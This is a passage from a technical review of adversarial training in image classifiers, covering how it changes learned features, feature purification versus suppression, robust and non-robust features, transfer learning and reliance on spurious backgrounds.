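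The rows for two and ten classes are for networks of moderate width. With the same number of classes, feature counts fell further on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. When Bereska and colleagues cut the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared and the loss in the early layers shrank.

They explain the results with two regimes, which depend on how much a task demands relative to the network's capacity. When capacity is scarce, the network cannot keep all its features and make them robust, so it keeps fewer, as Elhage and colleagues predicted. When capacity is abundant, the network can add features that help it withstand attacks, so the number of features rises. They suggest that the ResNet-18's early layers process fine details that an attacker can easily alter, while its deep layers represent the content of the image and can safely add features.

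Narrow networks are the ones that lose features under adversarial training, and they also lose the most clean accuracy, which fits the idea of scarcity. But in Ye and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training also lowered the clean accuracy of a standard-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 12 points. If the network's deep layers gain features, a general shortage of features can't explain that loss. The network might have lost particular features that predicted well, or its early layers might have discarded information that the deep layers could not recover.

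That comparison combines two sets of experiments, and the attack on the ResNet-18 may have differed between them. Bereska and colleagues give general training budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These are normal for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 even the smallest would be more than three times the usual 8/255. Their CIFAR-10 attack takes ten steps of 2/255, which add up to only 0.08, so the CIFAR-10 budgets were probably smaller.

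Some results also don't fit the two regimes. With three classes, a budget of 0.1 often raised the feature count and a budget of 0.3 lowered it. Networks with two classes sometimes had fewer features than those with three. Bereska and colleagues list these patterns as unexplained. They describe their findings as correlations because they didn't directly change the amount of superposition to see how it affected robustness.

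### Why the counts disagree

A difference in datasets could explain why Gorton and Lewis's results seem to conflict with those of Bereska and colleagues, even though both groups studied a ResNet-18. ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same network could be short of capacity on ImageNet but have plenty on CIFAR-10.

The two groups also measured different things. Reconstruction error depends heavily on how many features each input uses, while F measures how evenly the network spreads its activation over features across all inputs. Suppose a standard layer has 100 features and uses 50 at a time, and a robust layer has 1,000 and uses 5 at a time. An SAE with 8 active features would reconstruct the robust layer better, as Gorton and Lewis found, and F would also be higher for that layer, as Bereska and colleagues found in deep layers. Applying both measures to the same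 networks would show whether this happens.

F can also rise without any new features. In the example with four features, it went from 2.6 to 4 only because the shares became equal. Adversarial training could have this effect if it stopped a network from relying heavily on a few dominant features. A fourfold increase in F therefore doesn't mean that a layer has four times as many features.

Part of the change that Bereska and colleagues measured could also come from the scale of the activations. They trained their SAEs to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of 0.1 times the total activation of the SAE's features. If adversarial training doubled a layer's activations, the error would grow fourfold and the penalty only twofold, so the penalty would be half as strong relative to the error. In their tests, a weak penalty let the SAE split single features into several, which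 inflated the count. Gorton and Lewis had standardised each network's activations because the distribution of activations varied with the training budget, but Bereska and colleagues list no such step.

SAEs have other faults that affect both studies. They can merge separate features, miss some entirely, or produce features that play no role in the network. The results also depend on dictionary size and the random starting point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility", so an SAE that works well may still not give a reliable list of a network's features. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure only to compare networks, not as a literal count.

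Comparing totals also can't show whether a network replaced some of its features. The count would stay the same if the network replaced 50 fragile features with 50 robust ones, and would rise if it kept all its old features and added new ones. A network might also keep a feature and remove only its fragile part, which some researchers call feature purification. Bereska and colleagues suggest training a single SAE on a standard and a robust network together, so that researchers could match each feature in its dictionary across the two.

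## Are fragile features discarded, cleaned up or never learned?

Three theories differ on what adversarial training does to individual features. It may clean up a feature by removing only its fragile part, suppress the whole feature in favour of a more robust one, or keep the network from ever learning the feature.

### Cleaned up: feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that adversarial training mostly removes a small part of each feature that standard training has already found, rather than adding robust features or discarding fragile ones.

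Their proof uses a model of data called sparse coding, in which an input is

$$x=Mz+\xi$$

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are features at right angles to one another, z lists the strength of each feature, and ξ is noise. Each input contains only about k of the d features, with k below √d, and each feature present has a strength between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths, and the weights w*ⱼ are similar in size, so every feature matters about equally.

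After standard training, many neurons in a two-layer network have weights that look, up to scale, like

$$w\approx M_j+\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is one pure feature, and the second is a "dense mixture" containing a tiny amount of every other feature. Θ(k/d) means roughly proportional to k/d.

An example with a million features, 400 of them present at a time, shows why the mixture matters. For simplicity, we ignore the noise, set the constants in the theory to 1 and give each feature one neuron. Each present feature then has a strength of 0.05, the input has length 1, and the weighted sum that decides the label is typically about 1 in size. A neuron contributes only if its reading passes a threshold, so about 400 neurons are active. On a clean input, their mixtures change the output by 16%, toward the correct label.

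Suppose an attacker makes a change of length 0.02, spread evenly over all million features. Each feature changes by only 0.00002, but every active neuron's mixture adds up a million of these changes, and the output shifts by 3.2, which is enough to reverse almost any prediction. If the neurons were pure, an attack of the same length could shift the output by at most 0.4.

The proof explains how the mixture arises and why only adversarial training removes it:

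1. With random starting weights, some neurons happen to align slightly better with one feature than with the rest. Gradient descent strengthens that alignment faster than the others, so the neuron specialises. If there are somewhat more neurons than features, every feature gets at least one.
2. Each update also adds a little of the direction that correlates with the label on average, which is the weighted sum of all the features. These additions point the same way every time and build up into the dense mixture.
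3. A clean input contains few features and hardly overlaps with the mixture, so standard training gains nothing by removing it. The network reaches near-perfect clean accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data.
4. Adversarial examples overlap strongly with the mixture, so training on them removes it. This changes only a vanishing share of the total squared weight, yet robust accuracy becomes nearly perfect.

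The theory therefore predicts that each neuron keeps its main direction and that clean accuracy, which can't be lower than robust accuracy, hardly falls.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result without assuming a particular optimiser. In a closely related model, many different networks come close to the lowest clean loss. In those that also come close to the lowest adversarial loss, almost every neuron responds to only one feature. Their clean loss can exceed the minimum by an amount proportional to ε√k, but this gap vanishes for the small attacks the theory covers.

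Real networks lose much more. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where standard training gave 93.9% clean and 0% robust accuracy. They then ran adversarial training both from random weights and from the standard network's weights. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Attack | Random start | Start from the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 82.3% / 61.4% | 83.9% / 61.9% |
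| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.6% / 45.7% | 73.7% / 46.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.5, plus random noise | 78.3% / 59.8% | 79.2% / 60.0% |
| ℓ2, 1, plus random noise | 64.3% / 42.3% | 65.5% / 42.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by 10 to 30 points, so something other than the purification in the proof must be happening too.

Allen-Zhu and Li also compared the weights directly. For one layer at a time, they froze the earlier layers at adversarially trained values, gave the remaining layers standard training, and then switched to adversarial training. After the standard phase, robust accuracy was 0% even though the frozen layers were robust. After the switch, it was above 42%, and most neurons' weights still pointed in much the same direction. They give a cosine similarity of 0.8 as an example of close.

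That is a loose standard. At a similarity of 0.8, 36% of the squared length of the new weights lies in directions that the old weights didn't have, whereas under the theorem this share should be close to zero. They also stopped the last phase as soon as accuracy reached its earlier level, because neurons might otherwise swap roles. The experiment supports the idea that neurons keep much of their direction, but their weights could also have changed in ways that go well beyond cleaning.

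### Suppressed: a race between features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyses data in which robust and non-robust features are separate from the start. Each image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a faint texture.

In the simulation, each input has one patch with a robust feature of strength 2 and 15 patches with a non-robust feature of strength 1. The attacker's budget of 1.2 is enough to replace the non-robust feature with another class's feature, but it can only reduce the robust feature to 0.8.

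Let A be a neuron's weight on the robust feature and B its weight on the non-robust one. Early in standard training, each step increases them in proportion to

$$A^2\sum_p\alpha_p^3\qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2\sum_p\beta_p^3$$

where αₚ and βₚ are the strengths in each patch. The sums are 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one. From a similar starting point B grows faster, and its lead widens because growth depends on the square of the weight. Once the non-robust feature is enough to classify the training data, the loss is so low that learning almost stops, and A stays small.

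Under adversarial training, the attack multiplies each term in these sums by a factor of about

$$\Big(1-\min\big\{\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\text{strength}},\,s\big\}\Big)^3$$

where s starts near zero and rises as the network puts more weight on the feature. For the robust feature, ε/strength is 0.6, so the factor never falls below 0.4³ = 0.064 and A keeps growing. For the non-robust feature, the ratio is 1.2, so the factor reaches zero when s reaches 1, and B stops growing.

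In the simulation's first phase, which lasted about 150 rounds of adversarial training, the network mainly learned the non-robust feature and reached perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy. In the second phase, the non-robust weight levelled off while the robust weight and robust accuracy rose.

The fragile feature therefore stays in the network with a limited weight, so "suppressed" describes it better than "discarded". In the toy networks of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, however, the weights on all 70 small features ended near zero.

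Li and Li's theorems again imply no loss of clean accuracy, because every image contains both features and either is enough to identify the class. Suppressing the fragile feature lowers clean accuracy only if the robust feature predicts the class less well, as in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues.

To test the theory on real images, Li and Li made two artificial versions of each dataset. They optimised each new image until it produced nearly the same internal activations as a real one, in a standard network for the "non-robust" version and in an adversarially trained network for the "robust" version. They then measured how well other networks classified the new images.

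| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust version | Accuracy on robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.6% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
| SVHN, standard | 96.8% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 92.0% | 35.5% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.7% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.3% | 10.9% | 67.9% |

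On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did barely better than guessing on the non-robust version. On MNIST, accuracy on the non-robust version fell by almost 49 points, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. A network can evidently stop using many fragile patterns with almost no loss of clean accuracy when the robust ones identify the class well enough.

These results fit purification just as well. If a standard neuron is a feature plus a dense mixture, an optimiser can reproduce its activation by making an image that matches the mixture. A neuron cleaned of the mixture would not respond to that image, so accuracy on the non-robust version would collapse even if the network had kept every feature.

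### Never learned: the missing incentive

In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) start from data in which each class has two useful features, such as wheels and headlights for cars. In their example, 60% of the images of a class show both features, 20% show only one and 20% only the other.

A network first learns one of the two features, say wheels, which lets it classify 80% of the images. In standard training, learning headlights as well always lowers the error, because the network can then classify the other 20% without doing worse on the rest.

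In adversarial training, a new feature also gives the attacker something to exploit. Zhou and Pei borrow the dense mixture from the purification theory and assume that this mixture is large in a newly learned feature, because training has not had time to clean it. Suppose each learned feature in an image adds 1 to the score of the correct class, while the attacker can use the feature's mixture to add a₁ (for wheels) or a₂ (for headlights) to the score of a wrong class. The error on an image is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class, or 1 if the image contains no learned feature.

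With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and μ for the share of images that show only one feature, learning headlights changes the average robust error by

$$(1-\mu)\big[\sigma(1-a_1)-\sigma(2-a_1-a_2)\big]-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\,\sigma(1-a_2)$$

The last term is the gain on images that show only headlights, and the first is the harm on images that show both. Training does not favor learning the feature if the whole expression is zero or more.

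Zhou and Pei's example has μ = 0.4, a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 2.4:

| Images that show | Share | Robust error before | Robust error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wheels | 20% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Only headlights | 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Both | 60% | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| All images | 100% | 0.58 | 0.73 |

For an image with both features, the correct class gains 1 point from the headlights but the wrong class gains 2.4. The average robust error rises by about 0.15. (The paper has 2.9 in an exponent where its own numbers give 3.3, which would make the rise 0.10.)

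If the network never learns headlights, its weights should contain no direction for them, and its clean accuracy should be 80%. Headlights also differ from the faint signals that Tsipras and colleagues describe. They are as strong in the image as wheels, and are fragile only because the network has just begun to represent them.

The condition depends heavily on how clean the new feature is. With the other numbers unchanged, learning headlights lowers the robust error only if a₂ is below about 1.5. At 0.9, as clean as the wheels, it would lower the error by 0.12. A better network therefore exists, but training has to pass through a worse one to reach it. That obstacle may be smaller in practice, because the derivation compares a network without the feature to one that has it in full, while real training adds a feature gradually and could clean it as it grows.

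### Guidance from a cleanly trained network

If a network fails to learn some features during adversarial training, another network that has learned them might help. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" network instead of the bare labels. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a teacher trained in the standard way helps or harms an adversarially trained student.

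Zhou and Pei found that the effect of distilling from a standard teacher depends on the student's size. They compared five existing distillation methods, all using standard teachers, with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For a WideResNet-34-10, all five methods raised robust accuracy against PGD, by 1.4 to 3.8 points, and four raised clean accuracy. For the smaller ResNet-18, all five lowered robust accuracy, by 0.9 to 5.9 points, and four lowered clean accuracy.

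They concluded that the teacher's predictions are good targets but too hard for a small network to learn. Their own method, CKTAT, makes them easier in two ways. The student starts with the weights of the standard network, and a "temperature" setting softens the teacher's probabilities so that they are less confident. The loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x),S(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),S(x')\big)$$

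where KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, T is the teacher with temperature τ, S is the student, and x′ is the attacked version of x. The first term pulls the student's prediction on the attacked image towards the teacher's on the clean one. The second penalises the student for changing its prediction under attack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Accuracy against AutoAttack |
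|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.9% | 51.7% | 43.8% |
| CKTAT, β = 0 | 86.5% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| CKTAT, β = 6 | 83.5% | 56.8% | 51.9% |

With β = 0, both clean and robust accuracy were higher than with plain adversarial training, so some of the lost clean accuracy was avoidable. That part was only about a quarter of the loss, measured against the almost 95% that a standard ResNet-18 reaches in the experiments of Ye and colleagues.

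When Zhou and Pei removed the teacher from the β = 6 version, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. Starting from random weights instead of the standard network lowered each by about one point. But softened targets can also help by discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the student learned extra features. In Zhou and Pei's visualisations, though, CKTAT picks out more distinguishing parts of an image than plain adversarial training does.

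Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, suggest why a confident teacher can harm a small student. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong at their peak robust accuracy. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10.

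In their theory, the student cannot represent the robust feature in these images. If the teacher is confident about them, the student can match its predictions only by memorising noise, which makes the student less robust on new images. If the teacher is uncertain, the student gains little by memorising it. Their teachers were adversarially trained, but the same mechanism could explain why standard teachers harmed the ResNet-18 and why softening those teachers' predictions helped.

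The shrinking set of unlearned images is evidence that small networks fail to learn something that larger ones can. This favours limited capacity over a missing incentive as the explanation, since Zhou and Pei's condition doesn't include network size. Lee and Chung's proof can't show why the student fails, because it doesn't allow the student to use the feature.

### Which observations would tell them apart?

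The three accounts make different predictions for several tests:

| Test | Cleaned up | Suppressed | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track features from a random start | Features appear without their dense mixtures | Fragile features grow first, then stall | Some useful features never appear |
| Retrain only the last layer on clean images | Little change in clean or robust accuracy | Clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls | Little change in clean accuracy |
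| Look at the clean images the network now gets wrong | Hardly any | Robust features are absent or misleading | Only an unlearned feature identifies the class |

Carletti, Terzi and Susto ran the second test in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022). They took adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images.

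| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.3% → 88.8% | 68.3% → 67.2% |
| 1 | 80.1% → 82.5% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| 2 | 64.4% → 72.2% | 33.4% → 20.4% |
| 4 | 46.5% → 56.5% | 16.3% → 4.9% |

At the larger budgets, the frozen layers clearly still contained fragile information that the original last layer had not used, which fits suppression. Carletti and colleagues suggest that the unused features may be left over from early training, when attacks are still weak, which resembles the first phase in Li and Li's simulation. The unused information also counts against complete purification, because Xing and colleagues proved that a network with perfectly purified neurons stays robust when only its last layer gets clean training. At a budget of 0.5, the networks came close to behaving that way.

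Retraining the last layer recovered at most about a quarter of the clean accuracy these networks had lost, again taking 95% as the standard level. On ImageNet it recovered less, for example 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 with a budget of 3. The rest of the useful information was either missing from the frozen layers or stored in a form that a single linear layer can't extract. Carletti and colleagues also found that robust networks have more near-duplicate channels, which leave less room for other features. This is what one would expect if the network had never learned those features, but adversarial training could also have erased them and put duplicates in their place.

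Starting adversarial training from a standard network seems to directly test the missing incentive, because such a network should already detect both wheels and headlights. In the ResNet-34 experiment, this recovered only 4% to 14% of the lost clean accuracy. If failing to discover features caused most of the loss, starting with those features should have helped more.

This result is still compatible with the missing-incentive argument, however. At the start of adversarial training, none of the standard network's features is clean. If a₁ and a₂ are both 2.4 in Zhou and Pei's example, the robust error is about 0.04 lower without headlights than with them. Adversarial training could then drop the feature before cleaning it, so the network would discard a feature that it would never have learned from a random start.

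None of these experiments tracks known features one by one in a deep network trained on photographs. Li and Li followed robust and non-robust patterns only as groups, and Allen-Zhu and Li compared neurons whose features they had not identified. For a cleaner test, researchers could plant known features in real images: two equally strong marks per class, sometimes together and sometimes alone, and a faint pattern that the attacker can erase. They could measure the network's response to each feature throughout training.

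## Which generalize further, the features that are dropped or those that are kept?

Researchers can test whether robust features are less general, meaning less accurate on clean inputs from the same distribution, by training networks on one kind of feature at a time and comparing the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues did this in 2019 with altered versions of CIFAR-10.

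### Training sets with one kind of feature

Their robust training set is meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. They made each image in four steps:

1. They took a training image, such as a ship, and recorded the activations it produced in the network's last hidden layer.
2. They picked another training image at random, such as a frog.
3. They changed the frog's pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until the picture produced nearly the same activations as the ship.
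4. They saved the result with the label "ship".

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so features left over from it should not help a network predict the label. The same procedure with a standard network produced the non-robust set, whose images still look more like the frog than the ship.

They then trained new networks on each set in the standard way and tested them on the original test images, using ℓ2 attacks to measure robust accuracy.

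| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The network trained on the non-robust set scored 2.3 points higher on clean images. This fits the claim that non-robust features predict at least as well as robust ones on data from the same distribution. A network trained on the robust set was also somewhat robust, even though its training included no attacks, so vulnerability depends partly on the features in the data.

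The 2.3 points are an imperfect measure of the difference, however, because a standard network uses robust features too, and the procedure may have copied some of them into the non-robust set. The result also depends on the starting image. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, clean accuracy was 84.1% for the robust set but 45.6% for the non-robust one. They suggest that accuracy was lower for the non-robust set because its noise-based images differ too much from real photographs.

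### Wrong labels, right answers

Their second experiment isolates the fragile features better, because it leaves the visible content of each picture alone and changes the label:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog.
2. They chose a different label for it. In one version of the set they drew the label at random, and in another they always used the next class in the list, so that every dog became a "frog".
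3. They attacked the image, with a total ℓ2 change of at most 0.5, to make a standard network classify it as a frog.
4. They saved the altered image with the label "frog".
5. They gave a new network standard training on the whole set, then tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The training set looks mislabelled to a person, because the dog still looks like a dog and only the faint pattern added by the attack connects it to the label "frog". If such patterns were quirks of the network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, a new network could not use them to recognise real frogs.

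| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks learned patterns that also occur in real images.

The lower figures are more convincing. With random labels, the attack can also shift the robust features slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn a little from that. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. With the next class as the label, robust features consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that relied only on them would classify every dog as a frog, for example, and get no test images right. The actual network gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images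 and the next class for 16.2%.

A control experiment reversed this result. When Ilyas and colleagues built the training set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct class for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. Attacks on a robust network evidently add few fragile patterns that predict the class, so the new network learned from the visible content.

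The fragile patterns also remained predictive on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set with the same ten classes but a slightly different distribution. The networks trained on random labels and on next-class labels scored 55% and 44% on it, better than expected from their scores on the original test set.

These experiments show that fragile features predict the label, but not how much accuracy they add when a network already has robust ones. Suppose a robust feature and a fragile feature are each right 85% of the time. If they fail on the same images, dropping the fragile one doesn't lower accuracy. If they fail on different images, a network that uses both can be right more than 85% of the time, and it would lose that gain by dropping one. Li and Li's MNIST results look like the first case, since their adversarially trained network stopped responding to many fragile patterns and lost almost no clean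 accuracy.

### Other ways of training

A pattern can predict a label even if it is unrelated to the object. For example, if someone stamped a small mark on every training picture of a ship, a network could learn to recognise ships by the mark. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods, while a shortcut like the mark would help only under some.

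They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, following the first procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained networks on each version in four ways:

- Supervised learning trains the network to predict the labels.
- Contrastive learning trains it to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and different images differently.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of an image.
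- Diffusion trains it to remove noise from an image.

Only supervised learning uses labels at this stage. Li and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its representations, using the labels of the same altered dataset. They tested the classifier on ordinary images and scored each feature type by its relative usefulness:

$$\text{relative usefulness}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on the altered images}}{\text{accuracy after training on natural images}}$$

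They measured a feature type's general usefulness by the lowest of its four scores. On CIFAR-10, that score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For a method that reaches 80% accuracy with natural images, 0.307 would mean about 25%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning but 0.141 under diffusion, while the robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861.

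Li and colleagues also extracted fragile patterns from networks trained without labels, to see whether supervised learning was a special case. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%.

| Source of the fragile patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
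| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Every set worked best with the training method it came from, though the masked-image set did almost as well with contrastive learning. Attacks were similarly specific. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. But a simplified version of the contrastive attack lowered accuracy to 33.2%, so the separation is only partial.

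Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts and not real features. Their results show that robust features are useful to more kinds of learner, but non-robust features could score low without being shortcuts. An image in the non-robust set might look like a frog but have the label "ship". A method that ignores labels will mostly learn the frog, because it dominates the picture, and the method's loss doesn't reward keeping a faint ship pattern. The linear classifier then has to predict "ship" from a representation of a frog, and it would fail even if the faint pattern predicted the label perfectly.

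So the low scores are consistent with the finding that a supervised network can use fragile patterns to classify real test images more accurately. An adversarially trained classifier is normally supervised too, and the standard classifier it is compared with can use those patterns.

Li and colleagues also found that the robust features lose much of their robustness when a new network learns them. They built a robust set from a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks, gave new networks standard training on it, and ran AutoAttack on those networks with a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 3.5% after supervised learning and 0.2% after contrastive learning. The new networks could recognise the same objects, but they must have computed their features in a way an attacker could exploit. A feature's robustness therefore depends on how a network computes it as well as on the pattern in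 the image.

### Reusing a network for a new task

Transfer learning means training a network on a large dataset and then adapting it to a smaller one. Networks with higher accuracy on the first dataset generally do better on the second. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet, so we might expect robust networks to transfer badly.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite. They trained four ResNet-based architectures on ImageNet, both normally and adversarially with a range of ℓ2 budgets, then adapted them to twelve other datasets. They tested two ways of adapting the networks: training only a new linear classifier on frozen features, and fine-tuning all the weights. For each dataset they compared the best standard network with the best robust one. They chose the budget with one set of random seeds and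 measured accuracy with another, so that robust networks would not win just by having more attempts.

The table shows seven of the twelve datasets. Each pair of figures gives accuracy with a standard network, then with a robust one.

| New dataset | Frozen features | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% → 81.2% | 86.2% → 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% → 95.5% | 97.7% → 98.7% |
| Cars | 44.5% → 51.4% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
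| Aircraft | 38.5% → 44.2% | 86.2% → 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% → 69.3% | 88.6% → 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% → 92.1% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% → 92.1% | 94.4% → 94.4% |

The average gain across all twelve datasets was 5.2 points with frozen features and 0.8 points with fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues also got better results in detecting and outlining objects when they started from robust networks.

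The large gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 probably have a lot to do with image size. These images are 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them to ImageNet's usual 224 pixels turns each original pixel into a block of about 49 pixels. The enlarged images have no fine detail, so features that depend on it are of little use. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all twelve datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy on the other datasets changed with the training budget almost exactly as it did on the CIFAR datasets. Without the two CIFAR datasets, the average gain with frozen features is 2.7 points.

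The best budget also varied, from 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100 to about ten times less for most other datasets. The networks that transferred best to detailed photographs were therefore only slightly robust, and had presumably lost less of the fragile information than a network trained with a budget of 3.

Among networks trained with a budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10. But robustness seemed to have a separate benefit. One architecture scored 73.7% on ImageNet after standard training and 56.8% after adversarial training, yet after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the robust version scored 97.3% and the standard version 96.1%.

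A network can thus be worse at its original task and still have features that are more useful for other tasks. These measurements are from 2020 and cover only ResNets trained on ImageNet, so they don't show whether robust training would still help the much larger pretrained models in use now.

### Backgrounds that survive an attack

A robust feature can also be spurious, meaning that we would rather the network ignored it. For example, a network that relies on the water behind a duck may fail to recognize a duck that is somewhere else. Researchers call the features of the object itself core features.

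Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show why adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. They study a linear model with weights θ that predicts a number from normally distributed features. For an attacker with budget ε in the ℓp norm, the adversarial loss is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

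Here σ_θ is the typical size of the model's error without an attack, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ is about 0.36. The attack adds the term ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q measures the size of the weights. This size is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack.

Suppose a core feature and a background feature always have the same value, and the correct prediction is that value. The model can put all its weight on the core feature or split it between the two. Without an attack, both choices are equally accurate. The table shows the size of the weights for each choice, and for a third case in which the background feature is three times as large as the core one.

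| Weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1, background 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Core ½, background ½ | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Core 0, background ⅓ (background three times as large) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Splitting the weight between the features makes the model less vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. It doesn't help against ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every feature by the full budget. Using the background helps against ℓ∞ attacks only if it is larger than the core feature, so that the attacker's change is small by comparison.

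In real data, backgrounds match the label only some of the time, so relying on them adds error on clean inputs. An adversarially trained model still relies on them if doing so prevents more error under attack than it adds. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets shifted weight towards the spurious features. ℓ∞ budgets did so only when the spurious features were larger than the core ones.

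Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 at five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets each. One test used ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. They compared accuracy on backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on random backgrounds. The difference was larger than for a standard network in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ ones. Random backgrounds lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.7% of its original value, compared with 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5.

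Another test used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, land birds were on land and water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network, trained a new last layer on these images, and tested it on birds on both backgrounds. Accuracy fell more than it did for the standard networks when birds were on the wrong background, for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. In both tests, the drop generally grew with the training budget.

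The evidence on ℓ2 training is strong and agrees with the theory. The results for ℓ∞ training, five and six out of ten, are about what chance would produce, so they give little reason to think that it increases reliance on backgrounds in general.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared two kinds of distribution shift. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions but leaves each object with its usual background. Robust networks lost roughly as much accuracy on it as expected from their lower ImageNet accuracy. They lost more than expected on ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. The extra loss is consistent with robust networks relying more on backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the angle and rotation of objects, which could particularly hurt a network that relies on their outlines.

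In another experiment, they gave half the CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and the other half a green one. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A spurious feature can therefore make a network more robust.

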